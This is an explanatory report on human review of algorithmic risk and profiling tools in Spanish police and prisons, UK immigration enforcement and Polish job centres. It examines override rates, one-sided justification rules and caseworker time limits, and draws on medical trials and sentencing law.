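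The figures on later harm are alarming, but they don't show whether officers should have overridden the scores. About 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those it placed at low risk, reported further harm, according to The Star. The algorithm had scored 55 of the victims in a judicial review of 98 killings as negligible or low risk. However, harm after a low score doesn't prove that the score was wrong. If the risk is 14%, about 14 in every 100 women will come to harm even though the algorithm estimated the risk correctly. Whether a 14% risk should be called "low" is a separate question. To judge the officers, a reviewer would have to read the 55 files and look for warnings that the questionnaire missed and an officer could have seen.

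In October 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga (2026), *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That 1% is a share of ratings, not an override rate. In November, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the number of technical incidents in VioGén and its successor, VioGén 2 (Sánchez (2026), *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). A record of faults would help an auditor see what officers did on days when the system gave bad scores, which is the closest thing to a natural test of their attention.

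The assessment is also about to change. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment within VioGén 2, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. The next government will have to launch it, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). The 95% acceptance figure will then describe a questionnaire that is no longer in use, and the ministry will need to measure acceptance again from the new one's first day.

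### RisCanvi: changes in 1% of cases

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009, and about 800 psychologists, lawyers, educators and other professionals work with it. The short version has ten items and gives a low or high rating. The full version has 43 items and also allows a medium rating. It covers five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the conditions of leave, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The ratings go into reports that judges read when they decide on parole.

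The professional who prepares the report may change a rating that seems wrong. Jordi Camps, a rehabilitation official in the prison service, said this happens in only 1% of cases, according to Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*. Gemma Galdón, who runs Eticas, objected in the same article that without very clear instructions, some staff will always trust the software and simply approve its answer. Job centres in Poland also recorded a very low override rate.

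What the 1% figure means depends on what counts as a "case". A full assessment produces five ratings, so if staff changed 1% of ratings, and never two in the same assessment, they changed a rating in 5% of assessments. The rate also depends on which records are counted. The database that Dribia Data Research audited held 220,672 assessments, but 45,798 of these were exit records with every risk factor blank. Including those in the denominator would lower a true rate of 1% to 0.8%.

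The override rate also leaves out prisoners without a current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time. Some had only just arrived or were awaiting trial, and others had assessments that were past their six-month limit. Staff can't override a rating that doesn't exist, so an agency should publish the share of people without a current rating alongside its override rate.

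The 1% figure also doesn't show whether staff made the ratings harsher or more lenient. The direction matters because Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite research in which both experts and laypeople tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending. If most changes at the prisons make the rating harsher, they deserve a closer look than changes that make it more lenient.

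Dribia Data Research, which carried out the government's audit, had much better access than Eticas had to VioGén. It saw the source code, rebuilt the ten algorithms and compared their ratings with what prisoners later did. For general reoffending, the full version did not give a high rating to 81% of the people who reoffended. The auditors warned that they had far less data on reoffending than on incidents inside prison, and that preventive measures may have stopped some high-risk prisoners from doing what the tool predicted. They left out the procedures that staff follow after a rating, so the audit does not test whether staff correct the algorithm's errors.

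Even so, the audit assumes that a human will always validate the result, and concludes that Article 22 of the GDPR therefore doesn't apply. That conclusion is hasty, because under the 2018 guidelines the validation has to be real. RisCanvi staff have the authority to change a rating, but a 1% override rate can't show whether they consider using it. The auditors' most useful suggestion for overrides was to show staff which factors had raised or lowered each rating, so that they would have good grounds for agreeing or disagreeing.

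Eticas carried out a second, external audit, *Automating (In)Justice*, by reverse-engineering the tool with the Catalan group Irídia. The audit combined ethnographic work with a comparative analysis and found discrepancies in the risk assessments, according to Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit*. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), by a University of Valencia team led by Martínez Garay, studied both Spanish systems more broadly, drawing on data analysis and interviews with police officers, judges and lawyers. However, the team ended its research in November 2022 and added only fragments after that.

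The Catalan Justice Department answered criticism by citing the official audit, which it said had found a robust predictive capacity. It told Ara that RisCanvi is right 75% to 80% of the time and that it planned to have a new calibration working in 2025. Such a success rate is less impressive when most prisoners don't reoffend. Singh and Castillo tested the operational model on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. Its predictions were correct for 71.5% of them, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71%.

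In the same test, about 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended, and the model missed 84% of them, or roughly 460 people. If staff changed ratings at the 1% rate that Camps gave, they changed about 19, so they corrected at most about 19 errors. A 1% override rate is therefore not proof that the tool is right 99% of the time. Nor does it mean the staff were careless, because many of the misses were probably impossible to foresee. Castillo told Pascual that people who see the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm does.

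### Two agencies with the same rate

The problem is easier to see in an invented example, where we know which recommendations are wrong. Two agencies each handle 1,000 cases, and staff at each correctly override 10 recommendations.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Errors that staff catch | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 90 |
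| Expected catches in a test with 40 planted errors | about 40 | about 4 |

Agencies can have the same override rate even when their algorithms and staff differ greatly in accuracy. An agency with a good algorithm and alert staff could have a rate of 1%. So could an agency with a poor algorithm whose staff miss nine errors out of ten. A third agency could do worse than both and still have a rate of 1%, if 100 of its algorithm's 1,000 recommendations were wrong and staff missed them all but replaced ten right ones with wrong answers.

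A planted-error test can distinguish A from B because the tester knows how many errors there are. If staff treat the planted errors as they treat real ones, A's staff should catch all 40 and B's about four. Chance won't obscure a gap this large, because staff with a true catch rate of 10% will catch between one and eight of the 40 errors about 97% of the time. The test is too small for finer distinctions. Staff who catch 70% of errors would average 28 catches and staff who catch 80% would average 32, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of four.

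The test also needs cases with correct recommendations. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 errors and get a perfect score. A tester might mix the 40 wrong recommendations with 160 right ones and report both how many errors staff caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. Real errors may be rarer than one in five, and staff will probably check more carefully when errors are common, so the test may somewhat overstate the share of errors they catch in their normal work.

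### Making the test fair

The test must not affect real people. The safest way to run it is on closed cases, in a copy of the software that can't send letters, stop payments or change anyone's protection. Nobody should put a false low score into a live VioGén case to see whether an officer notices. Accidents sometimes create the same conditions, as when a software fault gave call screeners in Allegheny County wrong scores, but no agency should create them deliberately.

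The cases have to be realistic, and staff must be able to find the error. For Tom, the tester could take an old file, leave the sister's loan under "other income" and include a note of the phone call that explains it. A police case might pair answers that lead to a low score with an interview in which the woman describes her former partner circling her building every night. Experienced staff should agree on the right decision beforehand, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation. It would be unfair to choose a case only because it later ended badly, since the officer may have had no way of knowing that it would.

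The test should also match normal working conditions. If Tom usually has 15 minutes for a review and must fill in a form to override, he should have the same time and the same form in the test. A test without the form, like the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, would probably overestimate how many errors his office catches. An agency could run half its test cases with the form and half without. If staff catch far more errors without it, they had been noticing errors and letting them through.

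Finally, the agency must not punish anyone for the result. Staff who expect punishment will override anything suspicious during the test period and then go back to normal, so the test will not show how they usually work. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. Managers should see results for the office, not for named people. Individual scores would mean very little anyway, since each person gets only two or three planted errors.

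### What a high rate can mean

A high override rate can have several causes, so it does not prove that staff are thinking for themselves. The tool may be poor, or it may lack information that staff routinely have. If so, independent reviewers who read a sample of the overrides will mostly agree with the staff, and the overrides will cluster around certain kinds of case, such as those of claimants with irregular shifts.

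When staff are poorly trained, by contrast, reviewers will find the same misunderstanding in many overrides, often from people who attended the same course or joined in the same month. Staff may, for example, take a 40% risk score to mean that the person will probably offend, or count a factor again because they don't know that the algorithm has already counted it.

Staff who simply distrust the tool will override right and wrong recommendations at similar rates. A planted-error test can reveal this if it also tracks how often staff override the correct recommendations. They may have good reasons for their distrust, such as a bad launch or a year of obvious mistakes that the agency has since fixed.

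Distrust can also be selective. The ethics adviser Lorena Jaume-Palasí told Pascual that some people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject its advice when it conflicts with their prejudices. Camps, also worried about prejudice, suggested that some staff might penalise Roma prisoners or drug users. The total override rate could look ordinary while staff made ratings harsher for one group and more lenient for another, so an agency should also break down its overrides by group. Even a high rate doesn't show whether overrides improve decisions.

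## The paperwork for accepting and for overriding

An override rate doesn't count the overrides that staff considered but abandoned. Paperwork is a likely reason for abandoning them, and an inspector can time it on a test case in an afternoon. The inspector should time both choices, because a ten-minute override form deters staff much less if accepting takes nine minutes.

### Counting the steps

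The count starts when the recommendation appears on the screen and ends when the caseworker has nothing more to do as a result of the choice. An inspector can load a closed case into a test copy of the software, ask a caseworker to accept the recommendation, then reset the case and ask for an override. The count excludes the time the caseworker spends deciding whether the recommendation is right, because checking is a separate part of the model of Tom's choice.

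In Tom's agency, the results might look like this:

| | Accept the suspension | Override it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2 | 15 |
| Fields to fill in | 0 | 3 |
| Documents to attach | 0 | 1 |
| Minutes | 1 | 11 |

Overriding therefore takes Tom ten minutes longer than accepting, which is the figure used in the model. He has to enter a reason code, a paragraph and his manager's name, and attach the note of Dana's phone call. The minutes matter most, but the other rows help explain them. If Tom spends six of his eleven minutes looking for a note that is already in the agency's system, the agency could save him that time and still keep his explanation.

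Timing five or six caseworkers, some of them new, will give a reasonable median and an idea of the worst case. One caseworker isn't enough, because someone who keeps a stock paragraph in a separate document may finish in four minutes, while a new colleague may need twenty. The software's timestamps cover far more cases, but they also include time spent on phone calls and lunch.

The count should include forms that managers return. If they return one in five, and each return takes 15 minutes to deal with, the average override takes 13 extra minutes instead of ten. In the model, Tom would then need to be 42% sure that the recommendation was wrong, up from 37%.

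Some software also records cases in which a caseworker opens the override form, then closes it and accepts the recommendation. A few of these caseworkers will have changed their minds for good reasons. But if reviewers read a sample of these cases and find that many of the recommendations were wrong, the form is probably stopping overrides that staff had already decided to make.

It is also worth following a request until somebody acts on it. In October 2024 the UK Home Office launched Helios, a border system that includes watch lists. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time, but under Helios only the owner of the original data could do so. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), staff had no dedicated way to report an error and had instructions to leave personal information out of their reports,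 which made it virtually impossible to correct anyone's record. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.)

In the first ten days, border staff sent 87 data correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. A temporary reporting system arrived more than a year later. Measuring the process only up to the moment staff pressed "send" would have made it look quick. These staff were not overriding a recommendation, but an override request could also go to a team unable to act on it.

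### Finding a one-sided justification rule

An inspector can test for a one-sided justification rule by trying to submit an acceptance and an override, each with every field blank. If the software rejects only the override, it has such a rule. This test easily reveals a prompt like the one in the Australian aged care tool.

The rule may also exist outside the software. A manual might require staff to write a case note whenever they disagree with the score, or a local manager might keep a spreadsheet of overrides. The inspector can ask a few caseworkers to show everything they wrote about their last override and their last acceptance, and can also check old records. If every override has a written reason and only 2% of acceptances do, staff are following a one-sided rule, even if no manual contains it.

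Software can favour acceptance in less obvious ways. The list of reason codes may omit the most common reason, so staff have to choose "other" and write a paragraph. The software may also have a button that accepts 50 recommendations at once, while each override needs its own screen, and that button could easily matter more than the form.

A one-sided rule isn't always a large burden. If Tom had to write only one sentence, which took two minutes, he would need to be 23% sure before overriding, compared with 20% if he wrote nothing. The sentence might still put him off overriding if he expected someone to use it against him later, so the inspector should ask who reads the reasons.

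### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to suggest what its immigration enforcement staff should do next. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information request, includes the department's description of the tool. IPIC uses fixed "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the remaining cases in order of priority. Staff then accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not.

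The campaign group Privacy International obtained training material for the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

According to the Guardian, which reported on the manuals in November 2024, officials write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons when they reject a recommendation about "returns" (sending someone back to their home country). When they accept it, they click one button and confirm that they have updated the case on other Home Office systems.

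| Step for a returns recommendation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Write an explanation | No | Yes |
| Tick reasons | No | Yes |
| Enter the action in the main casework system | Yes | No action to enter |
| Time allowed to change the choice | Shorter | Longer |
| Minutes needed | Unknown | Unknown |

This is clearly a one-sided justification rule, but it is less clear whether rejecting takes longer overall. The Home Office told the ICO that an accepted action doesn't take place until staff add it to the main casework system. If adding it takes eight minutes and explaining a rejection takes three, accepting is slower. Staff may have to do the data entry anyway, in which case they might not see it as extra work caused by accepting. Only timing both choices, including the work in the casework system, would show which takes longer.

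Staff have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, which Privacy International treats as another push towards acceptance. But the reason may be practical, since an acceptance is harder to reverse once someone has acted on it. The longer period could even make rejecting feel safer, because staff can undo it. The shorter period for acceptances seems the more serious problem, because an official who notices a mistake the following week may be unable to withdraw the acceptance in the tool.

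Staff do have mistakes to notice. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which the records gave people the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The tool also processes data on health, vulnerabilities and detention, and an error in any of these could lead to a bad recommendation.

### Privacy International's complaint and the Home Office's position

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its 94-page complaint argues that the human review of both tools is inadequate. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* says some of the decisions may be solely automated and so breach Article 22. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* adds that the one-sided explanation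 and the unequal time limits are unfair to migrants because they discourage proper scrutiny.

The group wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. The tagging tool may be easier to challenge. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation but have no wider discretion, and an automatic "harm score" sets the minimum time someone must wear the tag. The Home Office used this tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

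The year before, in the freedom of information case, the Home Office had told the ICO that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate IPIC recommendations, that a caseworker always makes the final decision and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It also said that the tool only suggests which case to work on next and plays no part in deciding whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International disputes this because the training material mentions bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there.

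The Commissioner read the unredacted material and accepted the Home Office's account. This counts in the department's favour, but the Commissioner was deciding whether it could keep parts of the manuals secret, not whether its staff review recommendations properly. The lack of targets for acceptances helps, but an official still has to write the explanation and may have a target for the number of cases finished.

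The regulator had published no decision on the complaint by early December 2026. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the regulator was investigating, but the report included no statement from it. The delay isn't evidence for either side. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics were threatening the regulator with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. The Helios reprimand in November concerned a different system, but it shows that the regulator is willing to criticise the Home Office for giving staff no workable way to fix an error.

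*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, says the tool is still among the Home Office's current systems and calls it opaque.

The most important missing figure is the override rate. IPIC records whether staff accept or reject each recommendation, so the Home Office should be able to calculate it, preferably for each type of action. Without it, nobody outside the department can tell whether staff reject one recommendation in three or one in a thousand. The public also doesn't know how long an explanation has to be, how long staff take to write one or whether anybody reads it.

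The Home Office told the ICO that it checks its data and business rules every year by taking a random sample. That could reveal a badly written rule, but it doesn't test whether staff accept recommendations they should reject. Reviewers could extend the check by reading a sample of accepted recommendations without being told what the official chose.

### A trial in which doctors had to justify antibiotics

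The best evidence that a request for reasons changes behaviour comes from medicine. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers wanted to reduce antibiotic prescribing for infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds and bronchitis. They randomly assigned practices to none, some or all of three changes, which let them estimate the effect of each.

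One change was a software prompt for a written justification, which appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. The answer was added to the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to give a reason, and this one-sidedness was deliberate.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% with the justification rule, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The fall was about 7 percentage points larger with the rule (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 9 points). The large fall in the control group shows why an agency shouldn't judge a new form by comparing the year before with the year after. Part of any change may have other causes, including people knowing they are being studied.

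Clinicians could leave the box blank, so the time it took to type a reason probably wasn't the main cause of the effect. But they couldn't avoid a permanent note with their decision, which colleagues might read. In terms of the model, the rule seems to have added personal risk as well as paperwork. If the same is true in a benefits office, cutting the form from ten minutes to two may achieve less than you would expect from the time saved.

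The effect also faded. In the year after the prompts ended, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it kept falling in the control group. This is mildly encouraging for an agency that wants to undo a one-sided rule, because it suggests that people's behaviour moves back at least part of the way once they no longer have to give reasons.

Medical guidelines had already established that antibiotics were the wrong choice for the patients in the trial, so discouraging prescriptions was almost always an improvement. In casework, by contrast, nobody knows in advance which of Tom's overrides are wrong. The results support the claim that asking for reasons makes a choice less common, but they can't show that overrides deterred this way would have been good ones.

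Even with clear guidelines, the justification rule may have harmed some patients. In practices that combined it with feedback comparing clinicians with their best-performing peers, 1.4% of patients who had gone without antibiotics returned with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.4% in the control group. The other combinations showed no clear increase, so this difference may be due to chance.

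### A drug alert that was almost impossible to override

In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Taking both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia to either the alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist might step in.

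The alert had the effect its designers intended. After 57% of the alerts (111 of 194), clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% of the equivalent cases in the control group (20 of 148). But four patients who needed treatment got it late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The hospitals' ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early.

Four delays among 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%, and the trial was too small to show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. The trial is relevant to casework because the warning was usually sensible, yet the block still hurt people with unusual needs, the people overrides are meant to help. However, it tested a block rather than a form, so it doesn't show what effect a ten-minute form would have.

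Harm was also easier to notice in the hospitals than it is in most agencies. When a patient doesn't get an urgent drug, the problem becomes visible within days, and a board was watching for harm. If Tom's form leads to a wrongful suspension, Dana may borrow more money from her sister and never complain. An agency could therefore run a much more harmful procedure for years before anybody thought of stopping it.

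### Judges who must explain a departure

Some one-sided rules are set by law. Since 2017, New Jersey judges have received risk scores and a recommendation before deciding whether and under what conditions to release a defendant before trial. The scores estimate the chances that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Under the state's Criminal Justice Reform Act, a judge whose release order contradicts the recommendation must explain why in the release document. A judge who follows the recommendation doesn't have to provide that explanation.

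The rule is less one-sided than it looks, because the Act separately requires written findings and reasons for every order that keeps a defendant in jail, even when the judge is following a recommendation against release. The extra burden falls mostly on a judge who wants to release a defendant despite such a recommendation, or who wants different conditions from the recommended ones, such as an ankle monitor instead of a monthly phone call.

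New Jersey introduced the risk scores, almost stopped using money bail and added the explanation rule at the same time, so changes in detention rates don't show how much the rule itself affects judges. Kentucky also asks judges to explain some bail decisions, and the effect there is similarly hard to isolate.

A rule can require reasons both for accepting a recommendation and for overriding it, and still make overriding more work. Federal sentencing in the United States is an example, although its recommendations come from a rulebook, not software. The guidelines combine the offence and the defendant's record into a range of months in prison, which judges have been free to depart from since 2005. Judges must give reasons for every sentence, and for a sentence outside the range they must also give a specific reason on a form. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a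 judge who simply applies the guidelines will not necessarily need a long explanation. In *Gall v. United States*, later that year, it added that a major departure needs more support than a minor one.

Yet this hasn't stopped judges from departing from the guidelines. Fewer than half of federal sentences in recent years have fallen within the range, according to the US Sentencing Commission, although prosecutors requested many of the lower ones. But judges have secure jobs, feel strongly that the decision is theirs and are used to writing reasons, so a caseworker on a temporary contract may react very differently to the same form.

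Wisconsin has put some of the burden of explanation on judges who use an algorithm's score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), its Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but required them to explain which factors other than the score independently supported the sentence. Nearly any file contains such a factor, though, so a judge who relied almost entirely on the score could probably still write an acceptable explanation.

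### Why agencies ask for reasons

Agencies have good reasons to want overrides explained in writing. A caseworker might override recommendations to help friends or punish people they dislike, and having to give a reason makes this harder to hide. If an override turns out badly, a reviewer can see what the caseworker knew. Developers can use the reasons to find out what the algorithm is missing. If twenty explanations mention family loans, Tom's agency might add a separate field for them.

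These are strong arguments for recording reasons, but they don't justify recording them only for overrides. Suppose Tom overrides the suspension and keeps paying Dana. She has nothing to appeal, yet the file contains a full paragraph about her loan. If he accepts the suspension, she loses her rent money and has a much greater need for a human explanation, but the file contains only a score.

The same gap makes errors harder to trace. An investigator who finds a wrongful suspension will want to know whether Tom overlooked the loan, thought it counted as income, or knew the recommendation was wrong and accepted it anyway. If he accepted it without recording a reason, the record won't show which. Reasons given only for overrides are also a biased source for improving the algorithm, because they cover only the errors that staff noticed and had time to report.

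The reasons staff give are useful only if they are honest and specific. Staff in a hurry will learn which code gets them through the form fastest, and a developer who takes the codes literally may then fix the wrong thing. An agency can check by comparing a few dozen codes with the files. If "new evidence received" is the most common reason and most of those files contain none, the form is taking up time without recording the real reasons.

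### Overrides only, both choices or a random sample

Suppose again that staff at Tom's agency carry out 10,000 reviews a year and override 100 of the 1,000 recommendations to suspend, but none of the others. If each set of reasons takes ten minutes to write, the options compare like this:

| Who gives reasons | Forms a year | Staff time | Extra paperwork for an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who override | 100 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
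| Everyone, in every case | 10,000 | 1,667 hours | None |
| Everyone, when the algorithm recommends suspension | 1,000 | 167 hours | None |
| Everyone, in a random 5% of cases | 500 | 83 hours | None |

Asking only for override reasons takes by far the least paperwork time, which probably explains why it is so common. But the 17 hours don't include any harm from deterring overrides. This approach makes most sense where overrides are usually mistakes, as with inappropriate antibiotics in the trial, or where there is a serious risk of corruption.

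Asking for reasons in every case removes the gap, but it takes about a year of a full-time caseworker's time, mostly on routine reviews where the algorithm recommends continuing. Staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time, and they would have less time to check the files. Asking for reasons only when the algorithm recommends suspension takes a tenth of the time and covers the people with the most to lose. This looks like the best of the four options for Tom's agency, provided staff occasionally review a sample of the other 9,000 cases.

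The agency could go further and require reasons for every suspension but none for continuing to pay. Accepting the recommendation to suspend Dana would then take Tom longer than overriding it. If the antibiotic trial is a guide, staff would make fewer suspensions, including fewer correct ones. An agency should choose this only if it considers a wrongful suspension worse than an overpayment.

Asking for written reasons in a random sample of cases gives staff equal paperwork for accepting and overriding, and adds little work. The software should show that a case is in the sample only after the caseworker has decided, because caseworkers will otherwise take more care over sampled cases. It should then request the reasons immediately, while the caseworker remembers them. However, a 5% sample would include reasons for only about five of the 100 overrides, too few to reveal a pattern. The agency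 could sample more of the suspension recommendations, as long as the chance of selection doesn't depend on what the caseworker chose. Sampling also can't replace reasons that the law requires in every case.

Even when both choices require the same paperwork, overriding may take more effort, because "I agree with the score" is easier to write than an argument against it. The agency can narrow this gap by asking the same question for both choices, such as which document best supports the decision. To override, Tom would cite the note of the phone call. To accept, he would have to look through Dana's file for evidence that the £600 was income, and he might come across the note.

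## The time staff have to question a recommendation

Asking Tom to cite a document helps only if he has time to open the file. Suppose he moves to a busier office, where each caseworker has 40 cases to finish in a 420-minute day. Accepting a recommendation takes 10 minutes and overriding one takes 35. Accepting all 40 would take 400 minutes, leaving him 20. Each override adds 25 minutes, so he can manage at most 0.8 a day, or four in a five-day week. That limit is 2% of his cases, whether the algorithm is wrong in 1% of them or 20%.

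### The ceiling on overrides

The same sum works for any office:

highest override rate = (minutes available per case − minutes to accept) ÷ (minutes to override − minutes to accept)

Tom has 10.5 minutes per case, so his ceiling is 0.5 divided by 25. Because the spare time is such a small part of the day, a slight change in caseload moves the ceiling a long way:

| Cases a day | Minutes left if Tom accepts them all | Most overrides a day | Highest override rate |
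|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 38 | 40 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 35 | 70 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 30 | 120 | 4.8 | 16% |

Adding two cases a day uses up all the time Tom had for overriding recommendations, though a manager may think of it as 5% more work. Removing two cases would let him override more recommendations than abolishing a ten-minute override form, which would raise the maximum share he has time to override only from 2% to 3.3%.

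Even 2% is too high unless Tom knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. Suppose 15 of the 25 extra minutes go on checking and 10 on the form. If only one check in four turns up an error, each override takes him four checks and one form, or 70 minutes, and his maximum override rate falls to 0.7%.

Tom can exceed the ceiling by working late, leaving cases for tomorrow or hurrying the rest. If he accepts the other recommendations in 8 minutes each instead of 10, he has time for 3.7 overrides a day, or 9% of his cases. The claimants in his other 36 cases then get less of his attention, so an override rate above the ceiling isn't always an improvement.

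### Collecting the times

An inspector needs four figures: the minutes available, the number of cases, the average time to accept a recommendation and the average time to override one. The minutes available are easy to overstate. A rota may show 420, but a one-hour team meeting cuts that to 360, which is too little even to accept 40 recommendations if each takes more than nine minutes.

The times should be means rather than medians, because staff have to fit the long cases into the day too. If nine acceptances take 8 minutes each and a tenth takes 28, the median is 8 and the mean is 10. An inspector who used the median would conclude that Tom has 100 spare minutes a day instead of 20.

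Staff probably override more often in complicated cases, which would have taken longer anyway. If accepting the recommendation in those cases takes 20 minutes, overriding it adds 15 minutes rather than 25. The inspector can allow for this by timing both accepting and overriding on the same closed cases.

The 10 minutes staff spend on an acceptance under the present workload may also be less than the job needs. To find out, the agency can give experienced caseworkers a batch of closed cases with no quota. If they take 18 minutes per case, 40 cases need 720 minutes, and each caseworker is five hours short each day even if they override nothing.

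The ceiling is most useful when compared with the actual override rate and an estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong. If staff override 0.3% of recommendations but have time to override 2%, something other than time is limiting them. If independent reviewers find that 8% of recommendations are wrong, staff who can override only 2% will leave at least three-quarters of the errors uncorrected, however alert they are.

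### Poland's three profiles

Counsellors in Polish job centres had very little time and very rarely overrode the software that profiled jobseekers. From 2014 the labour ministry required job centres to sort every registered jobseeker into one of three profiles. The software took eight facts, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor filled in 16 answers during an interview, and a fixed formula turned all 24 items into a profile.

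The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, between 2% and 5% of jobseekers were in the first profile, for people likely to find work quickly. About two-thirds were in the second, which offered the widest range of help. Around 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, and some jobseekers didn't know they had been profiled, so the counsellor was the main safeguard against a wrong result.

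Counsellors could change a profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software recorded the change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. At the 2014 average of 234 jobseekers per counsellor, that comes to one or two changes each. Many counsellors knew how to make a change, since 49.3% of them had changed at least one profile.

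The interviews were short. At one understaffed office they took about 7 minutes, and the office processed 60 to 70 people a day. It isn't clear how many counsellors shared that work, but one alone would have needed seven to eight hours without a break. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification took five minutes to write, that was about as long as interviewing another jobseeker.

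AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason for the low rate of overrides, followed by fear of trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska likewise found that justifying a change took time and that the ministry could inspect every change. Counsellors saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change.

It is hard to say how much of the reluctance came from workload. The pressure was worst at the start, when job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. But later counts found that staff still changed fewer than 4% of profiles, so the initial rush can't fully explain the reluctance.

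*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of an algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, so blind trust doesn't explain their reluctance well. Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, the researchers concluded that the reluctance depended on the setting, including policy and how offices were organised. They also found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

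The earlier study shows how counsellors could work around the algorithm. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might find it difficult to take up work, but homelessness wasn't among them. Some counsellors ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", or asked further questions until a listed answer fitted. Others made sure homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their score. Choosing a different answer takes seconds and needs no justification, so a counsellor with five minutes per person has a strong reason to prefer it to an open override. The 0.58% therefore understates how often counsellors disagreed with the algorithm, though nobody knows by how much.

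Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, used the Polish system to develop a broader account of what affects frontline oversight. Earlier research had mostly looked for the cause in people's cognitive limits. This mixed-methods study identified four groups of factors outside the individual's head: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It is easy to find candidates for each in the Polish job centres:

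| Group | Example from Poland |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry wanted uniform decisions but also left counsellors the final say |
| Organisation | 234 jobseekers per counsellor, and managers whom staff feared |
| Professionalism | Some counsellors explained the questions in their own words, while others could simply read them out |
| Technology | A box for the justification, a permanent record and a green warning |

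These factors are hard to separate because they were all present at once. A counsellor who wrote no justification may have been short of time, afraid of the ministry or both. An agency that copied the Polish design and hired twice as many counsellors might get more overrides, but it couldn't estimate how many more from the Polish evidence.

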